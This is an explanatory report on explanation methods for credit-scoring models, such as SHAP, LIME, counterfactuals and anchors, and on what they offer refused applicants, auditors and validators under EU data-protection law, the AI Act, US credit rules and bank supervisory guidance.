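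The table shows what each method offers A and C.

| Method | Understanding the reasons | Contesting the refusal | Getting approved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A: debt, then income. C: time in job and income, in an order that depends on the baseline | Shows which entries are worth checking | Could suggest that a raise alone would help A |
| LIME | Same features as SHAP | Same as SHAP | Same error for A; credits a raise for C with 1.15 points when it would add 2 |
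| Nearest counterfactuals | A: debt. C: income or time in job, so one answer omits the other | Useful mainly if the applicant chooses which change to test | A: cut debt to 30%. C: either route |
| Anchor | A: debt over 30%. C: income of 40 or less and at most 2 years in job | Gives conditions to check against the facts | Works for A and C, but not for everyone |
| Global surrogate | The two exact rules explain both refusals | The one-rule version would approve C, so C would suspect an error that isn't there | The exact rules show every route |
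| Nearest neighbours | Shows that the model refused similar people | Helps only if the model approved someone very similar | Little, unless the list includes approved people |

An anchor doesn't always show what to change. "Debt over 30%" is also a perfect anchor for people with a low income and little time in their job, but lowering the debt alone would not get them approved.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

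The main ruling on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

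The Court held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. This right is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

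A court-appointed expert had said that the company should disclose its formula, the value it gave the woman on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A lender therefore can't meet the duty by sending C the 500 trees of a boosted model.

The Court said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, although the judgment doesn't name them or any other technique, and it leaves the decision to the Austrian court.

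The explanation must also make clear which of a person's data the company used. If the lender tells C only that an income above 40 would have led to approval, C won't learn that the model also used debt and time in the job. The safer reading is that a counterfactual needs to come with a list of the data used. A surrogate rule only imitates the model, so it may not describe the principles the lender actually applied.

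A company that considers the information a trade secret can't simply withhold it. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests at stake in each case. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing, while Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the organisation using a high-risk system must give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 86 does not require a particular explanation method, and it applies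 only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 of the AI Act formally already applies, though its starting date is confusing. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this summer's amendments left it in place. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made those amendments, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for systems like credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't cover it.

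But the postponed sections include Article 6, which sets out which systems count as high-risk. According to slides the Council of the EU published on the original proposal, no system is high-risk until Article 6 applies. C therefore can't make much use of Article 86 before December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after that date, so a private lender that keeps its old model unchanged may be exempt.

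BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article doesn't mention challenging a decision, but authorities and courts may read that purpose into it, as the Court of Justice did with the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

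The US duty is older and more specific to lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons, which the lender must send or provide on request. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons. A lender cannot comply by writing only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

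The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying how long would be enough.

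The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amendments to Regulation B in November 2025. They cover matters such as policies with discriminatory effects and statements that discourage people from applying, but not the duty to give reasons.

Lenders do not have to use any one method to choose the reasons. For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

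### How SHAP values become reason codes

Reason codes are the standard phrases that lenders use in these notices. A lender can produce them from SHAP values in four steps:

1. Calculate the applicant's SHAP values against a chosen baseline.
2. Discard the features that raised the score.
3. Sort the rest by size, treating closely related columns as one reason.
4. Translate the top few into standard phrases.

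In a simple scorecard, each factor adds points independently of the others. A factor's interventional SHAP value is then the applicant's points for that factor minus the average in the background data. The commentary's two methods therefore correspond to SHAP with two different baselines. In a tree ensemble, income and debt can affect the score jointly, so neither has its own points, and SHAP has to divide the joint effect between them. A lender would have to show that the results are still similar enough to those of the commentary's methods.

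The choice of baseline can change the order of C's reasons.

| C compared with | Income | Debt | Time in job | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 past applicants | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.0 | time in job |
| The 9 approved applicants | −1.8 | 0 | −1.1 | income |
| The 5 who passed with the lowest total, 2 | −1.6 | 0 | −0.4 | income |

Four of the five who only just passed had also been in their jobs for 2 years or less, so a short time in the job hardly sets C apart from them. So if the lender reports only the largest reason, C may be told about either time in the job or income, depending on a setting that the notice doesn't mention.

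Debt ranks first and income second for A under all three baselines. A notice that lists both could lead A to seek a raise, which would help only if it also lowered the debt ratio.

### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in 2017 that counterfactuals could give people what they need without explaining the model's internal workings. As Huang and Grote summarise the case, counterfactuals work with any model, take little computation and are easy to understand. Wachter and colleagues also thought counterfactuals could help people contest decisions by showing which factors had mattered.

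The argument is strongest for recourse. C learns that an income above 40 would have been enough, which C could not learn from a SHAP value or the word "income". The limits described earlier still apply, including the risk that the lender retrains the model before C can act on the advice.

However, a counterfactual can leave out an actual reason. C was refused because of the combination of a low income and a short time in the job, and each of the two nearest counterfactuals changes only one of these. A US lender that sent C only one counterfactual could be omitting a principal reason. Sending both solves the problem for C, but a larger model may have many counterfactuals.

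The lender chooses which counterfactuals to send. Huang and Grote cite Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's term for abusing this choice, "explanation hacking". In one of their examples, a hiring model would have accepted Kenji if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Only the second counterfactual gives him grounds to complain, though the first may be the smaller change.

The features that matter for contesting a decision are often ones that nobody can change, such as race or sex, so a search for recourse deliberately excludes them. Testing these features one at a time can miss their effect. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same file. A full check therefore has to test combinations of changes, and with ten yes/no features that the lender shouldn't use, there are 1,023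 of them.

### Why an explanation rarely overturns a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) judge a lender's decisions by the lender's own standard in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose probability of repayment is above 80%. If 85% of people with A's data repay, refusing A is an error by that standard, even if A would have defaulted.

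An explanation describes the model, so A can use it to find such an error only by comparing it with some belief about how lending should work. Suppose A's debt were 31%, and a counterfactual showed that 30% would win approval. A might object that two people who differ so little deserve the same decision. If A is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake could be approving the person with 30%.

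Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Even if the person's belief is correct, its conflict with a counterfactual or an anchor shows only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near their case. A conflict with LIME shows only that a predicted probability is wrong somewhere near it, which might not affect any decision. Most models make errors somewhere, so neither finding is enough to reverse A's refusal.

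### Evidence that can

They propose three kinds of evidence instead.

A refusal may rest on incorrect data. Suppose C's employer changed its name a year ago, and the lender recorded one year in the job instead of nine. With the correct figure, C scores 2 and the model approves the loan. A lender that trusts its model then has no good reason to refuse. C could find the error in a copy of the record, but not in a counterfactual about income. The Court of Justice noted that the GDPR separately guarantees people access to their data so that they can check it.

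Suppose the lender trains ten equally good models that differ only in arbitrary choices, and four of them would approve A. Whichever decision is correct, at least four of the models are wrong about A. This disagreement is a good reason to review the case, but it seems a weaker one than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, because the four models that approve A may be the ones that are wrong.

Applicant A might have evidence the model didn't consider, such as a parent who will guarantee the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that ideal predictions can't become less accurate on average when they use more information. But the lender has no model that includes the guarantee, so A has to persuade a person that it matters enough to change the decision.

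Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three. The right to express a view fits well with submitting new evidence. The claim about conflicting models is more speculative, since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* doesn't discuss them. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training extra models and answering every submission would be costly, but they argue that the right to contest could otherwise become meaningless.

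### Can explanations still help people contest?

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about a single counterfactual, but they set a lower standard. They consider evidence good enough if it shows a serious possibility of error and so triggers a review, even if it doesn't justify reversing the decision. They also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. If changing only a person's race would reverse a refusal, that person has strong grounds for a review, even if the model's prediction was accurate.

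An explanation can also show people which outside evidence to look for. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but wouldn't have if he weren't vegan. The usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue is a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He can see from the counterfactual why his diagnosis matters, although this doesn't prove the prediction wrong.

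The two papers recommend similar remedies. Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, and Freiesleben and colleagues would let them test alternative inputs. When C asks what the model would decide with nine years in the job, the answer is a counterfactual, but C chose the input and can support it with payslips. The limit on questions protects privacy and makes the model harder to reconstruct, but people may run out of questions before they find the error.

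Many applicants won't know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest giving them case workers who understand the model and the law. Someone at the lender must also be able to act on the result, because C's payslips are of little use if the only reply comes from the model that refused the loan. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions to a discussion paper on AI and found that most treated contesting an algorithm's decision much like contesting a person's, with an emphasis on human review. The GDPR likewise gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to human intervention.

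## Which explanations serve auditors, model validators and developers?

Applicant C has one refusal to check, but auditors, developers and model validators (who test a model before a lender uses it) have to judge thousands of decisions. Many of them can run the model on any case they like. SHAP values help them find suspicious columns and faults in the data. Comparing outcomes between groups is a better way to detect discrimination than reading explanations. Outsiders who see only a lender's explanations may be unable to verify them.

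### Finding leaked and spurious features

A leaked feature contains information about the outcome that the lender won't have when it uses the model. Suppose the training table counts the calls each borrower received from the collections department. Those calls start after a missed payment, so the column predicts default very well in testing, but it is always zero for a new applicant. A spurious feature merely happened to correlate with the outcome in the training data.

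Developers can look for both by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases. For the 20 past applicants, the interventional averages are 1.5 for debt, 1.0 for time in the job and 0.5 for income. If the model used the collections column, that column would probably have the highest average, and anyone who knew where its data came from would see the problem. But an average can hide a feature that rarely matters. A feature that moves the score by 3 points for only one applicant in 100 averages 0.03, so it helps to look at the largest values too.

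A ranking of features won't reveal a leak between the training and test data. The first three malnutrition models that Ralinirina and colleagues trained all had an AUC above 0.99 on test data. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The records covered 23 regions between 2010 and 2023, and the paper doesn't mention that the 208 training records and the 45 test records came from different regions. A region's record for one year could therefore be in the training data and its very similar record for the next year in the test data. SHAP and LIME consistently ranked rice production, rainfall and market prices among the top three features. These look like sensible predictors, but a model could also use them to recognise a region it had already seen. Testing the models on regions left out of training would show whether this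 happened.

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature can test this directly. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls two cases a responsive pair if they differ only in that feature and receive different decisions. One such pair proves that the model is sensitive to the feature. If 1% of the pairs that differ only in that feature are responsive, testing about 300 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding a responsive pair.

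Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, but by how much depends on the model. For a linear classifier, a single nearest counterfactual is enough, because it changes every feature with a non-zero weight. Anchors don't help in the worst case, although they saved many queries in the experiments. For a single decision tree, the auditor asks for the path behind each decision, and the number of queries grows at worst in proportion to the number of nodes.

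The result for counterfactuals doesn't hold for tree ensembles. Applicant A's nearest counterfactual changes only debt, though the model also uses income and time in the job. A developer with access to the ensemble can start by searching its trees for splits on the suspect column, without querying the model.

Nearest neighbours are more useful than feature rankings for dealing with wrong labels. The evidence comes from Tan and colleagues' experiment, which used images of digits and a simulated reviewer, so the benefit for loan records is unproven.

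### Testing for discrimination

A model can treat groups unequally even when the SHAP value for a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, is zero. Suppose the 20 past applicants belong to two ethnic groups of ten, G and H, and ethnicity is not an input to the model. Group G includes all eight people with low incomes and high debt. Its other two members have high incomes and low debt, and one has been in their job for a long time and the other for a short time. The model approves two of the ten people in G and seven of the ten in H.

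Interventional SHAP gives ethnicity a value of 0 for everyone, LIME gives it 0 apart from noise, and no optimal counterfactual changes it. All three are faithful to the model, which doesn't use that column. The gap between ethnic groups arises because income and debt carry much of the same information as ethnicity.

The conditional rule does detect this, giving ethnicity a SHAP value of −0.4 if A belongs to G. But this value doesn't prove discrimination either, because it would be the same whether or not the lender had a good reason to consider debt.

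The disparate-impact ratio compares outcomes directly by dividing the approval rate of the disadvantaged group by that of the other group, here 20/70 = 0.29. Under a common rule of thumb from US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning.

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) ran such tests on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression without sensitive attributes had a ratio of 0.67. Among people who should have qualified, the disadvantaged group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but its ratio was lower, at 0.58. Reweighting the training cases raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011.

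Anyone can read a logistic regression's weights, so the disparity in that model did not come from a lack of explanations. A reader could know exactly how the model scored each person without knowing how the two groups fared.

The advocacy group Better Markets (2026) argues that analysis of disparate impact is often the only way to detect discrimination through proxies. This is nearly right, but an auditor can also look for proxies by trying to predict group membership from the model's inputs. Both approaches require data on who belongs to which group, which lenders often don't have. A disparate impact ratio also doesn't show what caused a gap in outcomes between groups or whether the lender can justify it.

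At that point, SHAP can help explain the gap in scores between the groups. The average score is −0.2 in group G and 1.8 in group H. Because SHAP values are additive, the differences between the groups in each feature's average SHAP value sum exactly to this 2-point gap. With the interventional rule, debt accounts for 1.6 points, income for 0.4 and time in the job for none. The lender can then investigate whether its debt threshold predicts repayment, and whether another measure would do so with a smaller gap. Like any SHAP result, this division depends on the value function.

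Counterfactuals also measure how far each group is from approval. In G, half of the eight refused applicants have to change one feature and the other half two, for an average of 1.5. Each of the three refused applicants in H has to change only one. If approved applicants count as 0, the averages are 1.2 for all of G and 0.3 for all of H. Approval rates alone wouldn't show that refused applicants in G also have to change more features on average. However, the result depends on how we measure the difficulty of a change. Counting features treats cutting debt from 31% to 30% as no easier than cutting it from 90% to 30%.

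### Validating a model before use

Validators have to decide whether a model makes sense as well as whether it predicts well. Rule surrogates seem well suited to this because a validator can compare them with the lender's written policy. If the policy forbids loans to anyone with debt over 30%, the validator can confirm from the loan model's two exact rules that the model complies.

A shorter surrogate can't confirm this, because the exceptions may be among the cases it gets wrong. For example, a validator who relied on Takemura and Inoue's short rules for the credit-card data would have missed most of the defaults that the forest predicted.

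An exact counterfactual solver can check a policy more reliably. The validator asks for any approved applicant with debt over 30%, rather than the nearest approval. The solver either finds one, which is a violation to investigate, or proves that none exists. However, it can test only the policies that someone thinks to specify, while a surrogate may reveal a rule that nobody expected.

Validators can also compare the model with a simpler one. Ralinirina and colleagues trained a second version of each model with stronger limits on its complexity. The tree models' AUC barely changed. XGBoost's went from 0.992 to 0.997 after they cut the maximum tree depth from 6 to 3 and made other changes. Similar limits took the forest's AUC from 0.999 to 0.994, but the neural network's fell from 0.999 to 0.888.

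But it hardly improved the explanations. SHAP's stability score (where 1 means no change) rose from 0.90 to 0.92 for the forest and fell from 0.98 to 0.96 for XGBoost. With only 30 test cases, these small differences may not mean much. Ralinirina and colleagues advise checking for overfitting before auditing explanations, since an overconfident model can make the audit's measures uninformative.

### Monitoring a model in use

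Faulty data can badly affect a deployed model's predictions for a few cases without changing the model's average error much. Lundberg and colleagues tested this with records of how long hospital procedures took. They trained a model on the first year and simulated its use over the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a typical data-processing bug. The problem was not visible in the model's overall error.

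They found it by applying SHAP to the error instead of the prediction. For each case, SHAP then assigns each feature a share of the difference between that case's error and the average error. A useful feature usually gets negative values because knowing it reduces the error. In a plot over time, the values for the room 6 feature clearly changed when the swap began. The method also showed a gradual change in a feature that recorded atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. This feature reduced the error during training, became less useful over time and eventually made the predictions worse.

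This method needs the true outcomes. A hospital knows within hours how long a procedure took, but a lender may wait a year or more to find out who defaults. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes an earlier warning that needs no outcomes. It compares the ranking of features by SHAP values in the training data with the ranking in live data, using a score called NDCG. In its usual form, this is

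NDCG = [ Σ a(feature ranked i in live data) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(feature ranked i in training) / log₂(i + 1) ]

where a is a feature's average SHAP value, ignoring signs, in the training data. A score of 1 means that the two rankings are the same. The training order for the loan model is debt, time in the job, income. If the last two changed places in live data, the score would be 0.97. If debt and time in the job changed places instead, it would be 0.92, because mistakes near the top count for more.

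This kind of ranking can't detect a change in how people with the same data repay. Suppose interest rates rise and borrowers with debts of 25% start to default. If the applicants' data and the model stay the same, so will every SHAP value, and the score will remain at 1 while the losses grow. The lender still has to compare predictions with outcomes as they arrive.

*FMMO* (2026), a study of drift monitoring, uses TreeSHAP because its values are stable, so a change in them suggests a change in the data rather than sampling noise. It adds a global surrogate because features that contribute modestly to individual predictions may still have a large influence across the population.

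Monitoring teams also need to keep the background data fixed, because changing it changes the SHAP values even if the model and the applicants stay the same. A team that refreshed it every month could mistake the resulting shift for a change in the applicants.

### When an auditor sees only the explanations

What an auditor can establish depends heavily on access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can't do |
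|---|---|---|
| Model, training data and outcomes | Recompute explanations, look for leaks, search the trees, compare groups | Settle whether a disparity is justified from the data alone |
| Queries to the model | Test pairs and invented cases | Inspect the training data or how the lender tested the model |
| Past cases with their decisions and explanations | Check whether the explanations fit the decisions, compare groups if membership is known | Choose new test cases or recompute SHAP values |

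Yadav and colleagues assume that the lender answers truthfully. A provider that controls both the model and the explanations can make the explanations look harmless, so an auditor who doesn't trust the provider has to verify them before relying on them.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study how much data this takes. They treat an explanation as a region around a case plus a simple classifier that should match the model there. For A's anchor, the region is "debt over 30%" and the classifier always predicts refusal. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and an explanation for each.

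1. Choose an acceptable error rate within a region, such as 5%.
2. Split the sample in two.
3. For each explanation in the first half, find the cases from the second half that fall inside its region, and count how often the explanation gives the wrong decision.
4. Estimate the share of explanations whose error rate is too high.

The audit works only if enough cases fall inside each region. A's anchor covers half of all applicants, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 500 people whose predictions could contradict it. If an explanation covered one person in 100,000, the same sample would probably contain nobody it covers except the person it explains.

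Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this problem is unavoidable in the worst case. Let λ be the share of the population inside the smallest region. Every auditing method fails at least a third of the time on some model and set of explanations unless the sample size is at least roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also prove that a sample of about that order is enough when the other settings stay fixed, so λ largely determines how large a sample the audit needs.

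The region a local explanation covers can become extremely small as the number of features grows. In one example, the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different decision from the other two. Any linear explanation that applies within a ball around a case on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in that ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is 11% with three features and less than one in a billion with 20.

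They conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never audit its explanations well enough to guarantee trust. That seems too strong for simple tabular data. Their second theorem shows that explanations covering large regions can be checked, and they acknowledge that anchors can be auditable when there are few features. Refused applicants who pooled their decisions could test a claim such as "we refuse everyone with debt over 30%", because one approved person with more debt would disprove it.

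SHAP values fall outside this framework because they don't specify a region or a classifier. An auditor who knows the scores can check that each person's values add up to the score minus a common average, but not that the division among the features is right. Even an explanation that passes an audit may mislead in other ways, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for trust. They recommend giving an independent auditor more access to the model.

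Outcomes may be available even without such access. Applicants who know their group membership and the decisions they received can compare approval rates across groups without trusting any explanation. Volunteers may not be typical, however, so a large random sample from the lender would be better evidence.

### What supervisors now ask of banks

The current US guidance on credit models such as tree ensembles is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies on 17 April. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies describe good practice as testing a model before its first use, monitoring it afterwards, comparing its predictions with real outcomes and keeping adequate records. They also call for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are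 independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made.

The agencies mention explanation methods only briefly. Where examining a model's theory isn't practical, they suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" instead, without naming SHAP or any other explanation method. They also expect banks to validate models bought from vendors. A vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology, which leaves the bank with much the same problem as an outside auditor.

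None of this is binding. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. Its bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI. The law firm Goodwin, in *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), quotes an OCC report that lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI.

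On 4 November, the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, following an executive order. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that the framework applies more to generative AI and agents, and that the April guidance covers other models. A boosted-tree credit model therefore falls mainly under the April guidance.

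The OCC's supervisory framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when rating a system's risk.

Better Markets criticised the framework later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the framework doesn't address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, is inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk, and omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible.

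The complaint about inconsistency has some basis. The OCC tells examiners that banks don't need to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but according to Morrison Foerster, the governance section suggests that boards may set one. The complaint about reasons for refusal is harder to assess. Lenders still have a legal duty to give specific reasons, so applicants haven't lost a right. But examiners would still benefit from practical advice on testing whether the stated reasons match what the model did, and the April guidance doesn't provide it either. Better Markets has also called for independent audits of lending models, which would help only if the auditors had enough access.

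The nearest European counterpart, the EU's AI Act, is binding law. It will require providers of high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, to examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lawmakers have postponed these and other duties to December 2027.

### What an audit file should record

Sarpong and Commey argue that anyone who reports a feature attribution should also report its assumptions, because every attribution rests on some. Their survey covers only feature attributions, but the other kinds of explanation also depend on settings. The table lists what a second analyst would need to reproduce and judge each kind, with examples from the loan model.

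| Record | What can change without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, and whether the explanation covers the score, the probability or the decision | C's debt ranks first for the score and last for the decision |
| SHAP value function | B's income gets +0.1, +0.4 or +0.7 |
| Background data, including the number of rows and how the analyst chose them | A's income gets −0.4 against all applicants and −0.9 against approved ones |
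| LIME's random seed and sample size | With 5,000 artificial cases, the income effect has a standard deviation of 0.014 between runs |
| LIME's kernel width and bins | The income effect for A is 0.85 with the default kernel and 0.18 with a narrow one |
| Distance used for counterfactuals, and which changes the search allowed | C's nearest change is a higher income or a longer time in the job |
| Surrogate fidelity, overall and by subgroup | The one-rule surrogate matches 95% of all decisions, but 50% for people with low income and low debt |
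| Anchor precision and coverage, and the cases behind them | "Income 40 or less" has a precision of 90% among past applicants and 75% among artificial ones |
| Similarity measure for neighbours and prototypes | Raw distance can choose a neighbour whom the model treats differently |
| Outcomes by group, and the source of the group data | Ethnicity has a SHAP value of 0 while approval rates are 20% and 70% |

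A recorded seed lets someone repeat one run, but not judge how much the result depends on chance, so the file also needs the spread of results over several seeds. Fidelity by subgroup needs to be reported with the number of people in each group, since the 50% in the table, for example, comes from just two applicants.
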